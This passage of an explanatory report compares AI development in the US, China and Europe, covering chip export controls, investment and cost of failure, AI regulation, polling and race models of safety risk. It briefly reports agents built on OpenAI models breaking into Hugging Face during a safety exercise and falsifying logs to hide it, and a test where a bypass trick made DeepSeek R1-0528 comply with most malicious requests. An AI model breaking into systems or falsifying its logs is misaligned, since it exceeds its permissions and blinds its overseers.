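Chinese firms could also design their own chips and have a foreign factory make them. When investigators took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, they found processors made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea.

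The US Commerce Department moved against all three routes in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires sellers to get a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million TPP (*BIS Buys a New Toaster*, National Law Review, 2026). At 15,832 TPP each, 758 H100s are enough to pass that limit, as are 334 B200s. Moonshot has discussed renting at least 8,000 chips of the B200's generation in Europe. Sellers must collect the data centre's checks on its own customers, and if the data centre declines to provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knew. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies, and makes it harder for foreign factories to make chips for Chinese designers. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers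 have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

As written, the rule does not cover chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States. It also exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which video or product to show next, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is probably the largest customer in Johor. ChinaTalk estimates from a model that every ten percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month as of the end of 2028. Stopping half would mean a delay of five or six months, and the delay in model quality would probably be shorter.

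### Slower laboratories and a push for Chinese chips

Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which would push Kimi K4 to about the middle of 2027. Both reports come from unnamed insiders in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The new rule can hardly have caused Z.ai's delay, which was already under way when the rule took effect, and one insider partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation. The insiders expect the rule to cause further delays in 2027.

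Older evidence also suggests that the controls slow Chinese laboratories. In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, as officials had encouraged it to do, but failed and delayed the release, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). The Institute for Progress estimated that an American advantage of about 16 to one in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, but it found a lead of about 6.5 months and attributes the difference to distillation. By that estimate, the chip shortage does hold China back, but by about half as much as the compute ratio alone would predict.

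The argument that export controls speed up China's self-sufficiency in chips starts with market share. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese-designed chips to take nearly 90% of China's market in 2026, up from 45% in 2025, as Tom's Hardware reports. In December 2025 it had forecast about 50%. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and computing in 2027 and may move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new restrictions set "everyone back in China."

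American controls are only one cause of this shift. Beijing told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and regulators barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*. A larger market share also does not necessarily mean more computing. China's supply for 2026 is at most about 3.5 million chips, while demand is well above 5 million, and Mint's *China’s AI race* reports that Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment will probably slow.

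Huawei's substitutes for Nvidia's chips still lag far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. But Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does only about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's output will be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute.

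Two bottlenecks keep the figure low. One is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Chinese factories make little of it, and Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The other is the processor itself. SMIC, China's leading chip factory, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC fits 224 million. Huawei can make up some of the difference with bigger chips, but bigger chips are more likely to have flaws, so more of them go to waste.

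Huawei does better on some other measures. It links 384 chips into one fast system, while Nvidia's rack links 72, and its latest chip may move data to and from memory as fast per dollar as Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents, built at a cost of $6.4 billion. In early November its capacity was about 7% of Colossus 2's.

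In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, while Chinese AI may become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Both can happen because the two effects work at different speeds. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. If that is right, the controls give the United States an advantage for the rest of the decade but will have less effect on China afterwards.

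### Willingness to lose money

Most attempts to build a frontier model fail commercially, so someone has to be willing to stake a large sum they will probably lose. That willingness depends partly on temperament, but also on who provides the money and the consequences of failure.

Banks are badly suited to such projects. Suppose a company needs $100 million for a project with a 10% chance of bringing in $1.5 billion. A bank would get its money back one time in ten, so it would have to charge 900% interest to break even. Venture investors, who buy part of a young company, would share in the $1.5 billion and so need only two-thirds of the shares to break even. A country that finances its companies mainly through banks will therefore turn down projects that a country with plenty of venture capital accepts. Koranyi reported for Reuters that Luc Laeven, research director of the European Central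 Bank, called in a personal blog post for Europe to shift towards venture and equity finance and a more flexible labour market.

Labour rules matter because they help to set the cost of winding up a failed project. In *Cost of Failure and Competitiveness in Disruptive Innovation* (2024), Yann Coatanlem and Olivier Coste argue that big companies pay far more to restructure in much of Western Europe than in the United States, and that this pushes them away from risky technology. The effect is easy to work out. If a project costs K, succeeds with probability p, brings in W when it succeeds and costs a further F to wind up when it fails, its expected value is

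pW − K − (1 − p)F

In a hypothetical example, the same project costs $100 million in each of two countries, but shutting it down costs $20 million in one and $100 million in the other.

| Project | Winding up costs $20m | Winding up costs $100m |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot: 10% chance of $1.5bn | 150 − 100 − 18 = +$32m | 150 − 100 − 90 = −$40m |
| Safe project: 80% chance of $160m | 128 − 100 − 4 = +$24m | 128 − 100 − 20 = +$8m |

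A sensible company picks the long shot in the first country and the safe project in the second, even though the technology, market and managers' appetite for risk are the same in both. The long shot is worth trying if its chance of success is at least 7.9% in the first country and 12.5% in the second. This fits ECFR's finding that European companies put their research money into established industries.

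The explanation fits frontier AI less well than it fits, say, a carmaker that opens a large software division. Frontier laboratories have small staffs relative to their spending, and their biggest cost is chips, which they can rent out or sell if the project fails. Severance pay probably better explains why Europe's large companies never tried to build frontier models than why Mistral is small. In China the state takes on some of the losses. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes state-led funds that include $8.2 billion for AI start-ups. It judges that the policy helps Chinese companies compete, although officials also waste money, for example by allocating chips inefficiently.

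American investors are making by far the largest bet, increasingly with borrowed money. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that borrowing for AI adds to the risks in the global financial system, and called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, about two-fifths of Goldman's figure for their capital spending. Bondholders, like banks, earn only interest even if AI succeeds. If AI earns less than these companies expect, some of the losses will fall on lenders who did not intend to take a venture investor's risk.

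### Europe's few chips and its one indispensable machine

The EU plans to add compute, but modestly by American standards. Its flagship investment programme is worth $230 billion over several years, while American technology firms spent more than $400 billion in 2025 alone, according to Traders Union's *Europe at 5 percent of global AI compute while U.S. dominates*. When the European Commission announced the programme in 2025, it set aside €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", large data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, to be built with private partners. Five gigafactories filled with B200s would hold about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, fewer than Colossus 2 has now.

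Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe will still have only about 5% of the world's compute in 2031. A more ambitious idea is to spend roughly €800 billion over three years, or about €270 billion a year, on a European frontier model. Keynes likens this to a plodding weekend runner's dream of becoming an Olympic sprinter. The bloc spends $612 billion a year on all research and development.

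Europe is strong further up the supply chain. Chip factories use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, the shortest wavelength in use. A Dutch export ban keeps these machines out of China, which partly explains the weakness of Huawei's chips. Their manufacturer, SMIC, must print its finest patterns in several passes with older equipment, which slows production and raises costs. Epoch AI expects this to hold SMIC back until at least the end of the decade.

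The Netherlands also supplied 21% of China's imports of chip-making machinery in 2024, worth nearly $10 billion, so it could put more pressure on China by restricting more of those exports. ASML would then lose a large market, and Beijing would have more reason to develop its own machines. The Netherlands also does not act alone. Japan supplied 30% of those imports, and the first Trump administration had pressed the Dutch for the ban on ASML's most advanced machines. The joint share of the G7, the EU, South Korea and Taiwan in China's imports of this equipment has fallen from 89% to 81% over a decade. ASML gives Europe influence over who can make advanced chips, but European developers still have to buy theirs from Nvidia.

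## How regulation affects frontier development

Regulation probably explains little of Europe's distance from the AI frontier, although many people blame it. The EU regulates AI models more heavily than the United States does, but American companies that sell in Europe have to follow the same law, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them for only four months. Regulation probably explains more of the trouble that smaller European companies have in building products.

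### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that develops a model and offers it in the EU under its own name, wherever the company is based. As a guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). This is a low threshold, which models with about a billion parameters typically reach.

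Providers must document how they built and tested the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative within it. Developers who release their weights under a free licence are exempt from most of these requirements, but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

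The EU AI Act imposes heavier duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. It presumes that these models pose "systemic risk", meaning that they are capable enough to do harm across the whole European market. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. A provider may argue that its model is not capable enough to pose this risk, and the Commission may extend the duties to models below the threshold. Releasing a model under a free licence does not exempt it, so the duties also apply to the largest Chinese open-weight models if their developers offer them in Europe.

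This threshold is also low by 2026 standards. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, 10,000 of them would take about a month to reach 10^25 operations. A data centre the size of Colossus 2 could do it in under five hours. The law requires the Commission to adjust the threshold as the technology advances.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Companies with a turnover below €500 million face the €15 million maximum, which is more than 3% of their turnover. A company with a turnover of €300 million, for example, could be fined up to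 5% of it.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office has only 145 staff, with 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Providers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

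In July 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the Act. It conceded in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that the compliance burden had proved "heavier than expected", mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for AI inside products such as medical devices moved to August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Because the duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule, the delay helps companies that sell AI for hiring, lending or medicine but not laboratories training frontier models.

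### American rules

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. The nearest thing to a national rule is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, above all for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
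- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord names no common auditor and no testing method, as Business Standard points out, so each company can choose who examines it and how. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

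Binding rules come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and members of Congress have proposed national ones.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers training above 10^26 operations, with more duties for the largest | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
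| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same threshold, with most duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours, register with the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | The most advanced models | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Developers training above 10^26 operations | Report incidents, undergo audits, obey emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary |
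| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in the House | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, from operators earning at least $500 million from them | Keep the ability to shut systems down, obey shutdown orders from Homeland Security |

New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine is at most 0.2% of that revenue. The Kill Switch bill proposes harsher penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

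The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge their laws. In February 2026 the White House told a Republican leader in Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier bill there. The bill then died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

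The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress on 23 July, would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, now proposes to let stricter state laws survive, but her Republican partner has not agreed. Democrats take over both chambers in January, but President Trump can veto what they pass. Some members also want to ban certain capabilities outright, not just require tests and reports.

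### Chinese rules

China regulates the release of AI services more than the training of models. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research that the public cannot use. A service that could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and its output must uphold "core socialist values".

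In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee set numerical tests for these phrases in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*. A developer must draw 1,000 test questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of harmless ones. The limit on needless refusals matters commercially because a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject is of little use to customers.

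On 16 October 2026 Beijing also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. The draft would give Beijing a say over which models leave the country. The exemption and a promise of simpler licences for open-source exports leave room for Chinese firms to keep publishing weights.

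### Compliance costs and delayed releases

Safety rules cost a company roughly the same whether its model succeeds or fails, so they hurt small developers most. If compliance took a hypothetical $25 million a year in staff and outside testing, it would use 0.25% of a $10 billion budget and 12.5% of a $200 million one. The largest laboratories already publish safety frameworks, so the new laws partly require what they do anyway.

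Following different rules in different markets may also be cheap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) relays the argument that a developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents. It also relays the objection that the EU's code calls for safety measures in the model itself, and that a separate European version would cost more than applying those measures worldwide. On either view, OpenAI and Mistral both pay the cost of following the European rules.

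Some of the best evidence on how regulation affects innovation comes from French labour law. French companies that reach 50 employees must set up a works council, share profits with staff and follow extra procedures for mass redundancies. A company with 48 employees therefore has a reason not to invent something that would make it grow. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, 2023) compares French companies on either side of the threshold. The share of companies that patent drops sharply just below it. Companies usually patent more when demand in their export markets rises, but those just below the threshold respond much less.

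The economists fitted a model of the whole economy to these patterns and estimated that the rules work like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduce total innovation by about 5.4%. Only incremental innovation falls, because companies that accept the cost of growing tend to aim for innovations big enough to justify it.

These findings apply only partly to frontier AI. A laboratory spending billions will not stay under 50 employees to avoid a works council. It could keep its training just below 10^25 operations to avoid European duties, but it would give up the gains from more compute while its rivals kept them. A 5% loss is also far too small to explain why the United States has at least 15 times the EU's AI compute. The finding about incremental innovation also suggests a limited effect on frontier AI, although it fits poorly with the argument that costly failure pushes European companies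 away from risky technology in particular.

Rules can also hold up a release. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. Meta told Axios in July 2024 that it would not release its next image-capable models in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. These delays hurt European users and the companies that wanted to build on the models, but they did not slow training at the laboratories.

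Chinese approval rules can delay a model's public release in China. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after the first approvals under China's new rules. Because lag estimates use public release dates, a wait for approval can make a Chinese laboratory look further behind than it is. The American government can also cause abrupt delays, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off access for foreigners.

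### Investment, trust and incumbents

If investors expect a rule to reduce profits, they may put their money elsewhere before anyone has paid a fine. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, can be used to test this because it took effect on a known date, 25 May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a 2018 working paper by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. Relative to US deals, the weekly number of EU deals fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

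These large effects probably overstate the damage. The paper covers only the first few months, when investors were least sure what the law meant. If some investors moved money from Europe to America, the comparison also counts that money twice, as a European loss and an American gain. Young consumer companies that depend on personal data are also very different from a frontier laboratory, whose main cost is computing.

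Even if the figures are accurate, they don't explain most of the gap in venture investment between the United States and the EU. Together, the two falls would cut venture money by about half (0.824 × 0.604 ≈ 0.5). *AI power play*, a Euronews article by Batista Cabanas and Heinz, puts yearly venture investment in AI at $60–70 billion in the United States and $7–8 billion in the EU. Reversing the cut would double the EU figure to about $15 billion, and the United States would still invest more than four times as much.

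Defenders of regulation expect legal protections to make people trust AI more and use it more, which would give European companies a bigger market. The GDPR evidence on this is discouraging. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. In their model of the market, the law eventually reduces app use by about a third, so any gain in trust did not make up for the missing apps.

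App developers resemble the companies that build on AI models much more than the laboratories that train them. There are thousands of app developers, many are tiny, and a fixed legal cost can end a product that earns little. The app study is therefore a reason to worry about Europe's bet on applications, but it is almost no evidence about whether Europe could have had its own OpenAI. France was far ahead of the United States in AI use in early 2026, but this does not settle whether regulation builds trust, because the Commission could not yet enforce any rules against model providers.

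Fixed costs can also protect the companies that a law is supposed to restrain. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, such as providers of advertising and analytics tools, for European visitors in the week after the GDPR took effect. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than Google, and market concentration rose by 17%.

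Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) makes a similar complaint for American start-ups: standards designed for the biggest models still affect the small companies that build on them. The American laws try to spare small developers by starting at 10^26 operations and reserving many duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The EU's systemic-risk threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test. Schwab and colleagues estimate that Mistral's models fall below 10^26. Any that fall between the two thresholds carry the EU's heaviest duties but would escape the American frontier laws, so the EU's lower threshold may matter most to Mistral, Europe's best-known developer.

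### Draghi against Bradford

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known case against European rules in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report for the European Commission. He counted about 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and he argued that inconsistent and restrictive rules hold companies back at every stage of growth. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disagrees in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She attributes Europe's technology gap with the United States to a fragmented single market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws combined with a risk-averse culture, and a failure to attract foreign talent.

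Draghi and Bradford both want deeper capital markets and a single market that works. Draghi estimates that Europe needs an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year. They disagree mainly about EU-wide digital laws such as the GDPR and the AI Act, which Draghi considers one cause of Europe's lag, while Bradford thinks removing them would change little.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as regulation. Europe's 27 sets of national rules and its bankruptcy laws are both regulation, but Bradford classes the first as fragmentation and the second as attitudes to risk. Batista Cabanas and Heinz report that European AI companies wait 30% longer than American ones to close a sale and sign deals half the size, and they mostly blame regulatory differences between the 27 countries. A single European law can help with that. American technology companies are also asking Congress for a single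 rulebook. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents them, claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster adoption, based on its own assumptions.

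The evidence on finance mostly favours Bradford. American venture firms manage about $270 billion, compared with $44 billion for European firms, and only about 18% of Europe's venture capital crosses a border. Clark Parsons, who leads the European Startup Network, tells the EU to stop thinking about how to regulate, but he names finance as the main hurdle for AI start-ups. Lovable, a Swedish company that builds on American models, is registered in Delaware, which Parsons attributes to easier access to capital.

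### Timing, and companies under the same rules

Europe was behind well before the AI Act took effect. Stanford's AI Index counted 40 notable American models released in 2024, 15 Chinese ones and three European ones, and the Act's duties for such models began only in August 2025. The law could still have done harm earlier by worrying investors, because the Commission proposed it in April 2021. But OpenAI had already released GPT-3 in 2020, and no European company had a comparable model.

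Draghi's own report traces the gap much further back. It found that no EU company founded from scratch in the previous fifty years was worth more than €100 billion, while all six American companies then worth more than €1 trillion dated from that period. The GDPR and the AI Act are too recent to have caused this gap, though they may have widened it since. Older rules might explain it, since labour, bankruptcy and national company laws were in force throughout.

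China has had an approval system for AI since 2023, and its best laboratories have stayed within months of the American leaders. This suggests that strict rules do not necessarily keep a country from the frontier. However, the Chinese rules do not restrict training, and the state pays some of the laboratories' costs.

Companies under the same rules have also had very different results. Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha both prepared for the AI Act. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, with ASML as the lead investor, and kept building large models. Aleph Alpha had stopped trying to compete in large models a year earlier, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that a European language model was not enough of a business on its own. The American companies Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU's full code of practice and build the strongest models. Meta refused to sign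 it and has not overtaken them.

Comparing similar companies under different rules leads to much the same conclusion. Like every non-EU jurisdiction that Schwab and colleagues examined, Canada does not legally require developers to evaluate their models. It has excellent AI researchers, yet its leading developer, Cohere, is also below 10^26 operations. Schwab and colleagues chose jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, so their sample cannot be used to measure how much regulation holds back frontier development. Canada's example does show that light rules alone are not enough to produce a frontier developer.

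Google DeepMind comes closest to a controlled experiment on how regulation affects frontier development. Google bought the London company in 2014, four years before the GDPR took effect. Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, so DeepMind has worked under European privacy rules since 2018 while building frontier models with its American owner's money and chips.

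## Safety risk and the case for slowing down

Governments set rules, but developers also decide how much danger to accept. Safety risk appetite is the willingness to build or release AI that might cause serious harm. Investors take financial risks with their own money, but a laboratory that releases a dangerous model mostly endangers other people. The Chinese public is far more enthusiastic about AI than the American or European public, but public attitudes in all three places do not reliably predict what companies and governments do.

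### Public attitudes

In spring 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked 23,685 adults in 32 countries whether AI products and services "have more benefits than drawbacks". In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Ipsos polls online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the country as a whole, so the true gap is probably smaller. The question is also about products, and someone who likes a translation app may still want a laboratory to hold back a dangerous model.

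The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 28,333 adults in 25 countries, not including China. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half of adults in Italy and in the United States, which builds the strongest models, were more concerned than excited. These were the highest shares of any country surveyed, and the median was 34%.

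In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington foundation, surveyed 3,128 American adults about the trade-off between AI safety and speed. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Yet nearly four in five also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many Americans must hold both views, and respondents were not asked to choose between them.

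A 2024 Eurobarometer survey found that 84% of EU residents thought AI at work needed careful management. Hardly anyone opposes careful management, so the figure is weak evidence of how much progress Europeans would give up for it. All these polls predate Anthropic's Mythos model and the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) provides later evidence, reporting that voters of both parties opposed unlimited building of data centres in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Their reasons included pollution and noise, so this was not a vote on dangerous models.

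### Official positions and actual conduct

President Trump holds that the United States cannot risk slowing down. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said in September 2026, according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). Chinese officials talk more about safety and cooperation, and Xi Jinping has called for AI to remain under human control. China's foreign ministry also urged others to drop "fear-mongering and confrontation", according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”*. The EU has the most cautious AI laws, and Britain relies on testing by its AI Security Institute.

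Chinese laboratories often do less visible safety work than their government's language would suggest. Only three of 13 leading laboratories had published any safety evaluation by 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. The paper also cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models.

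American laboratories publish more safety tests, but the most alarming incident of 2026 was American. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Europeans use AI heavily in some of the countries with the strictest rules, and the EU has already postponed part of its AI law. Most people who answer surveys do not decide when a model is released, and those who make that decision have to consider their competitors.

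### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the effect of competitors on safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a catastrophe.

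In an example with two teams that know each other's capabilities, A has 0.7, B has 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. If A chose full safety, its score would be −0.3, and B could win with any safety level below 0.8. B would then get almost 0.8, compared with 0.5 for letting A win. B would therefore choose less than full safety, so A has to reduce its own safety to stay ahead.

The undercutting stops when A's safety is 0.4 and its score 0.3. To win now, B would have to go below 0.2 on safety, for a payoff just under 0.2. Losing gives B 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so B has no reason to overtake. A wins with a 60% chance of disaster, even though it had the better team and would have preferred to be careful. In general the most safety a leader can afford without tempting the runner-up is

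s = Δ / e

where Δ is the gap in capability, and s cannot exceed 1. With enmity at 1, A could afford only 0.2, an 80% chance of disaster. With enmity at 0.2 it could afford full safety.

The average risk of disaster depends on how many teams race and what they know. The table shows this risk when capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
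|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

With more teams, the leader is more likely to have a close rival. The expected gap between the best two teams is a third of the capability range when there are two teams and a sixth when there are five. It is also dangerous for teams to know where they stand. A team that doesn't know gains only a slightly better chance of winning from a small cut in safety, so the cut often isn't worth it. A team that knows it is just behind can work out exactly how much safety to give up to get ahead. Because AI models are publicly ranked, real laboratories are much closer to the right-hand column than the left.

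The model describes a single race with one winner and a lasting prize. Frontier AI has looked different so far, with several companies selling rival AI systems and followers arriving within months. The model applies to frontier AI only if a lead of a few months becomes permanent past some threshold, and people disagree more about whether that threshold exists than about the mathematics.

### What the 2026 models add

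*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a period of accelerating progress instead of a single race. The period begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose what share of their compute goes to capability research. Safety research produces knowledge that makes every later stage less dangerous, and going slower gives that knowledge more time to accumulate. Going slower also means spending longer with dangerous systems in use, and under some assumptions this added risk outweighs the benefit.

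In Gan's main case, racing laboratories finish the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that suited all three would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, without limiting its speed, would cut that chance only to 54%.

The laboratories race because each bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates, and each hopes to win the commercial prize by arriving first. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk of catastrophe, by 0.083. Without the prize, a laboratory would accept the delay for a reduction one-tenth as large. Gan concludes that most of the pressure to race comes from competition for the prize.

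Small restraints achieve little in this model. If laboratories halved the share of compute they put into capability research from 50% to 25%, they would finish in 22 months instead of 18, because compute doubles every six months and a slower laboratory has more of it at each stage. Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that, to take 69 months, they would have to put only about 0.06% of compute into capability research. That is close to stopping, at least in the early years, and much more drastic than "a common rule" sounds.

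One laboratory's restraint also achieves much less than a rule for all, since its rivals slow only part of the way. The White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. Openness could in principle, because if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. But real open-weight releases come late and leave out much of the research.

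Gan calls the numbers illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half their compute into research, then chooses the strength of the contest that produces this behaviour, so the model can't show that laboratories are racing this hard. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest produces the assumed behaviour.

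### A lead as room for caution

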